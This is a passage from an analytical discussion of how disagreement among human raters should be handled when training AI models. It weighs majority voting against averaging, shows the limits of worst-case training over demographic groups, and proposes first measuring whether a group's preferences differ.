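Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Averaging hides who disagreed, as majority voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, it preserves how strongly people felt overall. Training only on unanimous ratings leaves far less data, which may explain much of its poor result. Lower toxicity is an improvement by only one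 standard, so it doesn't show that minorities were better served.

### What this means for choosing groups

When demographic groups differ only slightly on average, worst-case training over those groups protects against a narrow range of populations. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men would object to a response, as in the calculation above. An ambiguity set of all mixtures of women and men then contains only populations in which between 45% and 50% object. A new set of users, 80% of whom object, would lie outside it, whatever their gender balance. Worst-case training over gender would also do little for the people who object today, since they make up about half of each group.

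Differences between participants are larger when characteristics are combined. If the effects of politics and ethnicity on emotional awareness add up in the regression, a conservative Black participant's odds of a higher rating would be about 1.8 times those of a liberal White participant, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. GLHF can include such intersections as extra groups, but each would have more sampling error.

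A more promising approach, suggested by the coffee study, is to set aside some data to find groups whose preferences differ from the average, then train on the rest. Age, gender and expertise were useful in that study because the researchers had checked that they predicted different tastes. A developer may still have reasons of principle to name a group that this check would miss, but it makes sense to measure the group's preferences first. If they hardly differ from everyone else's, reweighting the group's comparisons will change little, and the group may need other help, such as better data on the few questions where its members do differ.

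Clustering people by their preferences instead would need more answers from each person than these studies used. Ali and colleagues' participants each rated only five responses, and the coffee learners used one comparison per person.
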